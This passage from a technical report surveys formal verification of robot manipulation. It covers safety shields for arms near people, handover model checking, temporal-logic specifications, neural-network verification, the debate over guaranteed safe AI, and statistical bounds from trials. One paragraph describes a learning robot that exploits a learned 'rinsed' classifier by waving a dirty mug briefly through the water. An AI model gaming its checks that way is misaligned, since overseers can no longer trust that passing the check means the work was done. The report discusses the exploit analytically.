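On a real arm, the shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment. Most of the gain comes from allowing contact, and distinguishing clamping from free contact adds another 10 points.

Thumm and colleagues also had the arm clamp a force sensor 100 times, covering five body parts and four tool shapes, and no measurement exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the "body part" into the shield by hand, so this tested the control of the arm but not the tracking of people. In another test, the arm struck a pendulum, and the energy of the swing always stayed below the limit. This is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because the paper treats the energy of the swing as an upper bound on the arm's energy. It is a lower bound, since the pendulum can't gain more energy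 than the arm had.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about people. In the trials, a motion-capture system tracked them, and the shield needs a correct limit on the tracking error. A hand that grabs for a falling cup may well exceed the assumed 1.6 metres per second. When the shield permits contact, the guarantee also assumes that people don't make the impact worse by moving into the arm. TUMcps' *SARA shield*, the group's code repository, lists further settings that the user must get right, including the shape of the gripper and every fixed surface that could trap someone. The proofs cover only the mathematics, and the code is checked by ordinary tests that run about 85% of its lines.

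### Adding the check to a learned policy

The shield needs only the proposed motion, so it can also supervise a learned policy without anyone having to verify the policy itself. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, applied this approach to policies that output several actions at a time. Their filter, PACS, turns those actions into one smooth path and slows or stops the arm along it. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't give the policy inputs unlike those it was trained on.

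Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a filter that pushes the arm off its path to avoid an obstacle, in three simulated tasks with a moving ball on the table. With the other filter, the policy completed 4% of its attempts, probably because the detours led to situations missing from its training. With PACS, it completed 69% when the arm had to stop before contact and 72% when gentle contact was allowed. It completed 91% with no protection, so PACS still lowered the completion rate in these tests. The researchers also ran PACS on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and fed someone with a fork.

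PACS assumes that the measured positions of people and objects are correct to within a known error. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a shield that relies on learned vision to find the hazard. The shield reduced the share of simulated runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%, whereas a proof with valid assumptions would guarantee zero collisions.

Some safety properties of the arm can be enforced without information about people. *Limiting Kinetic Energy Through Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a safety layer that adds damping to keep an arm's kinetic energy below a set limit, whatever the main controller commands. The paper reports tests on a Franka Panda arm. Because such a layer doesn't track people, it can't let the arm speed up when the room is empty.

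### The logic of a handover

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied a robot's decisions rather than its motion. Their robot, BERT 2, picks up an object and holds it out to a person. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, pulling on it and touching it.

One study of robot handovers used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a finite model can reach. The tool, PRISM, can also compute the probability of an event. Assuming that each sensor reading was right 95% of the time, it calculated that more than 99.99% of handovers would succeed. The success rate was 80% in a later simulation and 88% in experiments with ten volunteers, where 88 of 100 handovers succeeded.

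The model was too optimistic for two reasons. The modelled robot never dropped anything, and its sensors could keep trying for 100 seconds, so an early mistake hardly mattered. Webster and colleagues changed the model so that each sensor gets one reading per handover, and they took its error rates from the experiments. They also added dropped objects and a software crash that had occurred once in 500 simulations. The new success rate is a simple product:

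0.929 (pull sensed) × 0.969 (hand sensed) × 0.98 (no drop) × 0.998 (no crash) ≈ 0.880

This matches the 88% from the experiments, but most of the model's numbers came from those same experiments, so the match doesn't show that the model can predict new results. The comparison did expose two wrong assumptions that PRISM could not have detected.

PRISM also gave a probability of 1 that the robot never lets go when the person isn't ready. In this model, however, the sensors never mistake an unready person for a ready one, and the person always behaves correctly. The experiments never tested this requirement because the volunteers were always ready.

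The model contained no distances or speeds, so PRISM couldn't check three of the requirements that matter most for safety: not closing the hand when a person is too near, starting at restricted speed, and staying slow within 10 centimetres of a person. The real robot broke the starting-speed rule in 20 of the 98 runs with usable data.

### What the verified parts have in common

| Component | Property proved | Model assumed | Tried on hardware | In service |
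|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp choice on a rocket nozzle | Returns the grasp with the best angle score | Hand-made translation of the program | Yes, the original program | No use reported |
| Surgical boundary control | Tool never crosses a boundary | Exact position, steadily changing force | No trial of the proved version reported | No use reported |
| Barriers for a da Vinci robot | Tool never enters an unsafe region | Equations for the tool's motion | Yes | University project |
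| Arm motion near people (SARA shield) | Arm stops before contact or stays below an energy limit | Bounded errors, limited human speed | Yes | Public code, no product reported |
| Braking for learned policies (PACS) | The same | The same | Yes | No use reported |
| Kinetic-energy limit | Arm's energy stays below a set value | Equations for the arm's motion | Yes | No use reported |
| Handover logic | Robot never releases the object early | Finite set of states, no false signs of readiness | Yes, but early release not tested | Research robot |

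These components have few variables. The surgical proof uses the tool's position, the surgeon's force and a list of planes. SARA shield represents a person as a set of simple capsules and does not model the person's intentions. The properties are also clear-cut, since a tool is on one side of a plane or the other. Where motion matters, the physics is known well enough to write down, and most of the motion controllers can slow or stop as a fallback.

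Turning a published proof into a product also takes much more work. Medical Xpress (2013) quoted Kouskoulas's prediction that such techniques would "change how people build robotic surgery systems". Thumm and colleagues call their shield certifiable, meaning that an assessor could approve it, not that one has. A manufacturer would still have to show that the shipped code matches the proved design, replace laboratory motion capture with sensors of known reliability, and get the complete installation assessed. Commercial arms generally rely on simpler safety-rated stops.

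## Why does full verification of a multi-step task remain research?

Researchers have proved properties of robot parts that have few variables, clear-cut requirements and well-understood physics. Housework has none of these features. Suppose someone asks a robot to take a mug from a cluttered sink, rinse it and put it on a rack. A proof of the whole task would have to cover every mug, every pile of dishes and every wet surface that the specification allows, from the first camera image until the mug stands on the rack. Nobody has produced such a proof, partly because it would take a great deal of labour, although AI is quickly reducing the amount needed. Nobody can yet state precisely what the robot should do, or how a sink full of dishes will behave, either.

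### Writing the specification

The specification has to mention order, because racking the mug and then rinsing it is a different task. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey the languages that can express this. One of the most widely used is linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For the mug, a first attempt might be:

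eventually (mug on rack) and (mug not on rack until mug rinsed) and always (nothing broken)

This formula has loopholes. A mug that stands on the rack for one second and then rolls back into the sink satisfies it if nothing breaks. So does a mug that the robot rinses, drops into greasy water and then puts on the rack. Both loopholes are easy to close by requiring that, from some moment on, the mug stays clean and on the rack.

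The statements in brackets are harder to fix. A program has to decide from numbers whether each one is true, and any simple test lets through something that a person would reject. (The thresholds here are made up.)

| Phrase | A test that a program could run | What passes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A mug | A vision network labels the object "mug" | A measuring jug with a handle |
| Rinsed | The object spent five seconds under the tap | An upside-down mug with coffee dried on the inside |
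| On the rack | The object is at rest within 1 cm of the rack | A mug that leans on a wine glass and will fall when someone takes the glass |
| Nothing broken | The gripper never felt more than 20 newtons | A saucer that slid off the pile and onto the floor |

Stricter tests can make the task impossible. If the specification forbids moving any other dish by more than a centimetre, the robot may be unable to get the mug out.

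Even a good test needs good measurements. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of checking what a robot has done. It finds that true-or-false tests on a task's final state work only in simulation, where the physics engine provides every object's exact pose. One system it covers, SafeManip, checks rules about the order and timing of events, but it also relies on the simulator's state, and its developers left a version for real robots to later work. Wan and colleagues also point out that a run can pass a test on the final state and still fail the task. For example, a robot that carries the dirty mug straight to the rack would pass a test that checks only where the mug ends up.

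*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise in which people write the formula and neural networks determine whether its basic terms hold. For example, a network trained on photos of clean and dirty mugs could classify a mug as "rinsed". The proof would then be about whatever the network classifies as rinsed. If the robot also trains or plans to satisfy the network, it may find motions that make the network misclassify a dirty mug, such as waving it briefly through the stream. Wan and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated this kind of exploit with language models rather than robots.

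Once the terms are fixed, software can construct a plan that is guaranteed to satisfy the formula. This is called synthesis, and it needs a model that lists the states and the actions that lead from one to another. Six states are enough for the mug, which can be in the sink, in the gripper or on the rack, and rinsed or unrinsed in each place. The software searches the model and returns "pick, rinse, place". If picking can fail, the software can return a strategy that tries again, but it can then guarantee that the mug eventually reaches the rack only by assuming that picking doesn't fail forever.

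The plan is correct for the six-state model, in which the action "rinse" leads to the state "rinsed" by definition. The model leaves out the physical difficulty of carrying out the three actions. A robot could instead learn the task by trial and error, with the formula as its goal. But Manganaris and colleagues cite a 2022 result showing that, for all but the simplest temporal-logic goals, no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour after any finite number of trials.

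### Contacts that keep changing

The first of those actions, pulling the mug out of the pile, involves many contacts. In a two-dimensional model, each contact point can be in one of four modes: apart, sticking, sliding one way, or sliding the other way. If the mug can touch the gripper, a plate and the wall of the sink, those three contacts have 4³ = 64 possible combinations of modes. If the combination can change at each of ten time steps, there are 64¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 36 years to check them all. With six contacts, there would be about 10³⁶ sequences.

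The count rules out checking these sequences one by one. It doesn't prove that the problem is hopeless, because many of the sequences are physically impossible and a good proof can cover a huge number of cases at once, as a loop invariant does. The count also simplifies the real sink, where the mug can slide in any direction along a surface, not just two.

The modes matter because the equations of motion change when a contact does. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains how this affects the usual certificates. One common certificate is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like number that keeps falling until the robot reaches its goal. A function that falls steadily while the mug moves through the air may jump when the mug hits a plate, because the forces on the mug change abruptly. The engineer may then need several functions and a proof that switching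 between them is harmless. The paper describes finding such functions by hand as difficult for robots with many joints and complex contacts.

A Lyapunov function also shows only that the robot reaches its goal or stays near it, so the robot may still press too hard on the way. A control barrier function can rule this out. It is a quantity that must never fall below zero, such as 20 newtons minus the contact force. Zhang and colleagues report that barriers for force are harder to design than barriers for position, partly because the force depends on the contact mode. Force barriers also need a reasonably accurate model of whatever the robot is touching.

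Accurate positioning can also conflict with limiting contact force. Suppose the controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, and the rack is 5 millimetres higher than the camera estimated. The arm's target is then 5 millimetres inside the rack, so it presses with 100 newtons. Lowering the stiffness to 2,000 newtons per metre reduces the force to 10 newtons, but the weight of a mug full of water then pulls the arm further off its path. Many robots use such soft control near surfaces, which limits the damage from a wrong estimate but doesn't correct the estimate.

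A third approach, reachability analysis, computes every state that the robot might reach. Zhang and colleagues rate its guarantees among the strongest available, but the exact computation is feasible only for simplified systems. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and the mug adds 12 for its position, orientation and motion. A grid with ten values for each variable would have 10²⁶ points, even without any plates. Faster methods exist for arms that move through free space, including the shields that keep an arm away from people, but those methods only have to model the arm.

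The most complete proof for motion through contact is still for fingers that close around a flat object and push it into a known pose. It assumes no friction, two dimensions and an outline known in advance. A mug under a pile of plates violates all of these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues don't count simple pick-and-place as a contact-rich task, because the contacts stay fixed after the grasp. They found no benchmark that compares safety methods on the same contact-rich task, so they scored the methods by their own judgement.

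Engineers also know the physical quantities only roughly. Two fingers can hold a dry 350-gram mug with a squeeze of 3.4 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.5. If the mug is soapy, with a coefficient of 0.2, and holds 300 millilitres of water, they need 15.9 newtons. The robot has to choose its first squeeze before it can lift and weigh the mug. Rubber fingertips also deform, a film of soap gets thinner as the fingers press on it, and a contact may slip a little before it holds. Coulomb's friction law, on which most grip proofs depend, models none of these effects.

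### Policies too large to check

A robot that handles such a messy sink today would probably use a learned policy, so a complete proof would have to include the neural network. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which units were "on" and which were "off", the network would be a linear function, which is easy to check. But 60 units can be on or off in 2⁶⁰ patterns, the same as the number of contact sequences above, and current robot policies are much larger, with billions of adjustable weights.

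Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in polynomial time would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found such a method. NP-hardness describes the worst case, however, and exact tools succeed on many small networks.

Approximate methods avoid the patterns by carrying ranges of values through the network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with a tiny network that computes max(0, 2x + 1). If x is between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 is between −1 and 3, and the output is between 0 and 3. This range is exact, but ranges don't record how quantities are related. If two units both output x and a later unit subtracts one from the other, the true answer is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −2 to 2. Over many layers, this overestimate can grow until the bound is useless.

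Manganaris and colleagues report that current tools often handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. The best robot policies use transformers and diffusion models, which these tools mostly can't analyse yet, though some researchers have started working on it.

The network also runs many times during a task, and each of its actions changes the next image. In *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in long tasks, a simulated robot called its policy an average of 142 times per attempt at stacking three cubes. A proof about the task would have to cover all of those calls, along with a model of how the cubes move and what image the camera produces after each call.

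Since nobody can define correct recognition mathematically, Albarghouthi turns to provable partial properties, such as a limit on a robot's speed. Such a limit doesn't even require a proof about the network, since a few lines of ordinary code after the network can cap the commanded speed.

Safety filters such as PACS extend this idea to more complicated limits. They are probably the most practical use so far of formal methods with learned policies for keeping an arm away from people. But some filters are partly learned, which can weaken the guarantee. Wan and colleagues describe a filter by So and colleagues whose safety theorem holds for an exactly computed function. The working version approximates that function with a neural network, and the experiments left out the check that would extend the theorem to the approximation. Tan and colleagues supply such a check in separate work.

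A filter also can't make the policy complete the task. A robot could keep every force under 20 newtons and still put the mug on the rack without rinsing it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between choosing a sensible plan, which a large vision-language model can help with, and keeping the contact forces within limits, which still depends on the control layer below the model.

### Joining the steps

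Even if researchers verified every action separately, each action would have to end in a state that the next action's proof covers. Suppose the proof for pulling out the mug guarantees that the gripper holds it at a tilt of at most 20 degrees, and the proof for rinsing covers tilts of up to 10 degrees. Both proofs are correct, but neither covers rinsing a mug tilted by 15 degrees.

One solution is to work backwards from the goal. The engineer first computes the set of states from which placing the mug is certain to succeed, then looks for a rinsing motion that always ends inside that set, and then for a pulling motion that always ends where the rinsing motion can start. Wan and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. One, called PARC, computes starting states and plans that guarantee a robot will reach its goal without hitting an obstacle. Another builds a library of short motions,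 verifies each in advance, and lets the robot chain them together.

These chains work well when each motion reduces the uncertainty, but handling a mug often adds to it. Suppose the rack tolerates an error of 5 millimetres in the mug's position. If rinsing can shift the mug in the gripper by 3 millimetres, the error before rinsing must be at most 2 millimetres. If pulling the mug out can leave an error of 4 millimetres, the chain no longer guarantees that the mug will be within the rack's tolerance. A camera could measure the mug again between steps, but certified bounds from camera images are mostly much wider than 2 millimetres. Chou and colleagues include camera errors when they calculate reachable states, but their bound holds with high probability rather than certainty, and only for situations close to the training data.

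Probabilistic guarantees make the joins between steps easier to satisfy, but the risk of failure adds up. If a task has twenty steps and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To reach 99% overall, each step would need to succeed about 99.95% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time but failures aren't independent, the overall success rate can be anywhere from 80% (the union bound that also applies to keypoints) to 99%. The simulated cube-stacking policy closely followed the pattern for independent steps, succeeding 50% of the time with three cubes and 17% with six.

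The same arithmetic applies to errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy proven safe for n steps in a model of the world. They argue that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we should expect the policy to be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a model that is 99% reliable per step, a perfect proof therefore also gives a lower bound of about 82% on the probability of safety over twenty steps.

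A robot can at least choose its early actions with the later ones in mind. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that multiplies the estimated success values of all the skills in a sequence and looks for the actions that maximise the product. A robot using this planner might grasp the mug by the handle because a grasp on the base would get in the way at the rack. But the robot learns these estimates from data, so a high product predicts success without guaranteeing it.

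The standard way to join proofs in software is with assume–guarantee contracts, in which each component's guarantee becomes the next one's assumption. According to Manganaris and colleagues, nobody has yet applied them to learned robot policies at the scale of a practical robot. One difficulty, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, is that some AI components have no specification that could serve as a contract. They cite work that tries to infer the contracts between components from a specification of the whole system.

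Another approach is to verify each module with whichever method suits it and collect the results. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to a simulated version of NASA's Mars rover. People on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, but in the simulation a program decided how to patrol three waypoints while avoiding high radiation, and when it was too windy to open the rover's arm and mast.

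| Part of the rover | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making program | Model checking | After ordering a move to waypoint A, the program eventually believes that the rover is at A |
| Link between that program and the sensors | Dafny proof | The program chooses no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | Model checking of the message exchange | Every command eventually gets a result |
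| Assumptions about the environment | Runtime monitors | Wind and radiation readings are never negative |

The first row describes only where the rover believes it is, so the property still holds if the wheels slip in sand and the rover believes it is at A when it is 10 metres away. All four rows could be true of a rover that never arrives. Ruling this out would require showing that the rover reports success only when it has reached the waypoint, which depends on wheels, sand and sensors. Similarly, we could prove that the planner of the robot at the sink will come to believe the mug is clean, even if the mug is still dirty.

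The study shows that a mixture of methods can cover much more of a robot than any one method can. The monitors are especially useful because they check assumptions that the Dafny proof relies on but can't establish. But Cardoso and colleagues left linking the four kinds of result to future work, so the study contains no theorem about the mission as a whole. They also worked entirely in simulation and assumed that the battery never ran out.

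### Would cheap proofs be enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues think AI could make much more ambitious verification practical. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They acknowledge that strong guarantees require a lot of specialised labour even for simple software, and propose training AI systems to do most of it.

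AI's progress in mathematics supports this part of their argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The length of a proof is no longer a convincing reason to think a robot task can't be verified.

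But the Riemann hypothesis was an unusually convenient target because mathematicians have agreed on its one-sentence statement since 1859, and its truth doesn't depend on any measurement. The corresponding theorem about the mug would need definitions of "rinsed" and "broken", a description of every allowed sink, and physical laws for wet contact. A proof checker can confirm that the theorem follows from these definitions, descriptions and laws, but it can't confirm that they match the real kitchen.

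Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on this point. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson accepts that AI will help prove theorems but argues that the hardest parts come earlier, in modelling the world, specifying what should happen and measuring the initial conditions.

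Dickson's best example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so about 80% would remain even with perfect software. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A mild version of this problem occurred in the nozzle study, where the real gripper couldn't always reach the required force.

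Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair defence of writing the model down, since an engineer can test a friction value only if it is stated, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a good enough model of a sink.

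Ammann adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model only has to be cautious enough to include whatever really happens, not exact. A model that puts the temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is accurate if the true value is 20, though imprecise. The main question is whether the robot can still do anything useful under such a cautious model. For the soapy mug full of water, that depends on the friction bound. If the model allows any friction coefficient above 0.1, the robot must squeeze with at least 32 newtons. If it must also stay below 20 newtons to protect thin china, no grip can be certified. But if someone tests wet mugs and finds that the coefficient is always above 0.2, then 16 newtons is enough, and a proof becomes possible that even a better theorem prover couldn't have produced without that measurement.

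One reader commenting on Ammann's essay called the whole programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another replied that the proposal was then less than a year old and that funded projects would test it. For manipulation, Dalrymple and colleagues offer the example of a household robot, but it gives critics little to examine. Its specification lists cleaning rooms, fetching items and "ensuring no harm comes to humans", phrases that need definitions at least as much as "rinsed" does.

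Cheap proofs would help with each obstacle to a different degree.

| Obstacle | What cheap proofs could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Contact sequences | Find arguments that cover many sequences at once | Some motions may have no such argument |
| Friction, deformation and slip | Cover wide ranges of values | People have to measure the ranges, and wide ones may permit no useful motion |
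| Large learned policies | Verify a filter, or simpler code that replaces part of the network | Correct recognition still has no definition |
| Joins between steps | Find every mismatch between one guarantee and the next assumption | Sensors have to confirm each handover on the real robot |
| Specification | Show what follows from a proposed wording | People have to decide what they want |

AI can also help more directly with the last row. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases in which two versions disagree. For example, it might flag that a specification is unclear on whether a mug counts as rinsed after five seconds upside down under the tap. Finding that loophole before the robot is used would be a real improvement on discovering it afterwards. A person would still have to decide whether the mug counts as rinsed, and would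 have to notice if the AI left out an important question.

The British research agency ARIA funds work on guaranteed safe AI through its Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that it had dropped plans to train its own specialised AI because general AI models were improving faster than expected. For the same reason, the programme broadened its tools from the control of physical systems to software and hardware. Dalrymple also cited the speed of results in information technology, so the change is not an admission that physical systems are out of reach.

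Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, in *Safeguarded AI*, is close to the critics' view of where the remaining risk lies. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need better tools for examining those. The programme focuses first on cybersecurity, where specifications can be much more precise. "Robotics in human environments" appears only in an appendix, in a long list of possible applications.

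Narrowing the mug task is another way to make it provable. Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defended the approach in a comment on Ammann's essay by pointing out that engineers design systems to be simple enough to analyse. For instance, a DNA synthesis machine can refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, which stops it from making something dangerous without requiring a model of the human body. A kitchen could likewise use one approved type of mug, a rack with a slot for each one, and a fixed spray that rinses for a set time. Each change replaces a vague term with a measurable one and removes some of the possible contacts. A proof might then be possible, but it would no longer cover the cluttered sink.

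## What can trials show about a manipulation system that cannot be proved correct?

A team that can't prove its robot will rack a mug can still have the robot try 50 times and count the successes. The team can use that count to calculate a range that very probably contains the true success rate. The range is often wider than people expect, and it applies to future attempts only if they resemble the trials.

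### From a count to a bound

Suppose the robot racks the mug in 45 of 50 trials. Its true success rate might be 90%, but an 85% robot could have been lucky, and a 95% robot unlucky. The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, keeps every rate that would make the result reasonably likely. Its two ends are the rates that solve these equations:

- lower end: P(45 or more successes in 50 trials) = 0.025
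- upper end: P(45 or fewer successes in 50 trials) = 0.025

The solutions are 78.2% and 96.7%. If many teams computed such intervals from their own trials, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

A quicker textbook formula, based on the bell curve, is unreliable near 100%. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a range from 100% to 100%. The exact lower limit is 83.2%, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also prefers the exact interval to the popular Wilson interval, which can contain the true rate less often than its stated confidence level. The exact interval avoids this problem but is somewhat wider.

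If each trial fails with probability f, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when f is 0.0099, so 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. (The bound is one-sided because only the upper limit matters here.) A robot that racks 1,000 mugs a day could still drop almost ten of them.

If a robot has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million picks would therefore require about 3 million trials without a failure. At one minute each, the trials would take almost six years, running continuously. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million.

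Comparing robots also takes more trials than most teams run. According to *Physical AI*, a team needs about 356 trials of each policy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to certify policies without looking inside them, meets this condition by drawing a new starting state and new disturbances for every trial. Real trials often share a set-up or an operator. If a team repeats ten mug positions 30 times each and the result depends entirely on the position, its 300 trials contain only ten independent results. If all ten are successes, the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%, compared with 1% for 300 independent successes.

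The team also has to decide in advance how many trials to run, and then report all of them. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row. A company that films ten such runs and shows only the best has a 76% chance of showing a flawless one.

### Scores on practised tasks

Learned policies can be very reliable on tasks they have practised. *RL-100* (2025) describes a method that improves policies through trial and error on real robots. The policies succeeded in all 1,000 trials across eight tasks, including folding towels, pouring and making juice. The upper limit on their average failure rate is 0.3%. If each task had 125 trials, the upper limit for any single task would be 2.4%.

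Generalist, a robotics company, reports an average success rate of 99% for its GEN-1 model on simple tasks, after one hour of robot data per task. The Robot Report lists unbroken runs of more than 1,800 block packings, more than 200 folded boxes and 86 folded T-shirts. If these were planned sets of independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limits on the failure rates would be about 0.2%, 1.5% and 3.4%.

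Tasks that depend on feeling a contact are much harder. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on 100 human demonstrations of each task, then tested each policy in 30 trials per task, with the same 30 starting positions for every policy and one minute per attempt. Two of the policies used only a wrist camera, and two others also received fingertip touch readings on four of the six tasks.

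| Task | What counted as success | Best policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door by its knob | The door opens by at least 5 degrees | 30 of 30 | 88–100% |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | The screw resists a small twist | 17 of 30 | 37–75% |
| Take one utensil from a full bin | One utensil is on the table and the others are still in the bin | 16 of 30 | 34–72% |
| Thread a nut onto a screw | The threads engage | 14 of 30 | 28–66% |
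| Pick up a thin card | The gripper holds the card firmly, clear of the platform | 14 of 30 | 28–66% |
| Plug in a charger | The charger doesn't move when pushed further in | 6 of 30 | 8–39% |

These rows slightly overstate performance, because they show the best policy for each task, chosen after the results were known. Touch readings didn't raise the success rates overall. With the Allen key, both policies that used touch tended to stop too early when the key slipped in the gripper, apparently responding to the slip as if the screw were tight.

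The definition of success matters as much as the number of trials. One policy opened the door in 29 of 30 trials, but the force at the robot's wrist exceeded 40 newtons in 63% of the trials. Xiang and colleagues counted a forceful opening as a success. In *ForceWAM*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule, under which a trial failed if it needed a safety stop or human help. One task also required the robot to slide a tool along a path while pressing with 5 to 15 newtons. Their policy succeeded in 85% of trials, while the rival methods succeeded in 10 to 20%. However, each evaluation had only 20 trials per task, so the policy's 17 successes leave an interval of 62 to 97%.

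Partial credit can also raise a score. *Copper-Policy* (2026) reports an average score of 96.3% over 150 trials of three tasks, counting a towel folded with a visible crease as half a success. The robot fully completed 142 trials, or 94.7%.

Policies can also score poorly on tasks they were trained to do. The real-robot part of *RoboDojo* (2026) has 18 two-armed tasks, such as hanging mugs and inserting a charger. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task and then had ten trials at each. Three evaluators scored every recording without knowing which policy had produced it. The best of ten policies, π0.5, completed 12.8% of its trials, while people operating the same robots remotely completed all of theirs. In ContactBench, π0.5 opened the door every time. A success rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of policy, task, robot and training set.

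### When the conditions change

A bound from trials covers future picks only if they come from the same mixture of situations. (Conformal prediction depends on much the same condition.) Suppose a robot succeeds with 95% of china mugs and 60% of glass ones. If nine in ten trials use china, its average success rate is 91.5%. In a kitchen with equal numbers of each, the average falls to 77.5%, although the robot hasn't changed. A team that recorded the material of each mug could calculate the new average, but it would have no data on enamel mugs if the trials didn't include any.

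Trials can show that a policy fails when the task differs slightly from its training. Xiang and colleagues replaced the 60-millimetre doorknob with a 55-millimetre one, and all four policies failed in all ten trials. The policies closed the gripper to about 59 millimetres, as they had in training, which was too wide to grip the smaller knob. In another test, the knob looked the same but had to turn 80 degrees instead of 60 to unlock the door. Three policies turned it about as far as before and almost always failed. The fourth, which used touch, turned it further and succeeded in 53% of trials.

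Lighting and clutter can have a similar effect. *RoboDojo* varied backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects together in simulation, and the score of π0.5 fell from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100. The policy with the highest score under standard conditions fell from 22.0 to 1.6. These tests don't show how much of the drop came from lighting alone.

Wear is easy to miss because trials rarely last long enough to show it. A team can run 300 picks in a few days with new rubber pads on the gripper. After months of work, the pads may be smooth and grip less well, and none of the 300 trials would have tested worn pads.

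A software update creates a different system, so the old bound doesn't carry over to it, even though updates often help. *Physical AI* warns that even a change in how often the controller runs, or in how many past images it receives, alters the system that the trials measured. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute reports in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* that, after finishing its evaluation, it found an error in how it had prepared its training data. A policy retrained without the error would need new trials.

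The Toyota evaluation is otherwise a good example of how to measure the effect of changed conditions. The team ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. For each starting arrangement, the evaluators ran every policy in random order without knowing which was which. They used an overlay on the camera image to put the objects back in the same places. Other people then rechecked about 27% of a larger set of trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

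The team compared policies trained on a single task with policies first trained on hundreds of tasks and then tuned to one. Success rates fell on most tasks when conditions changed, but the broadly trained policies held up better. In simulation, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones. Testing only under familiar conditions would have missed much of this advantage. The team chose difficult tasks, aiming for success rates near 50%, so its absolute rates don't predict how often a working robot would succeed.

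Homes vary even more than laboratories. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoid robots made by the company Figure completed 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Without Figure's data on human behaviour, the rate was 9%. A trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task.

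### General AI models as robot controllers

In 2026, general-purpose AI models began to outperform specialised policies on tasks that neither had practised. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robot arm directly through code that it wrote during the task, without demonstrations or ready-made grasping routines. It completed 104 of 108 real trials, which gives an interval of 91 to 99% for its success rate. Two specialised policies completed 49 and 30 trials.

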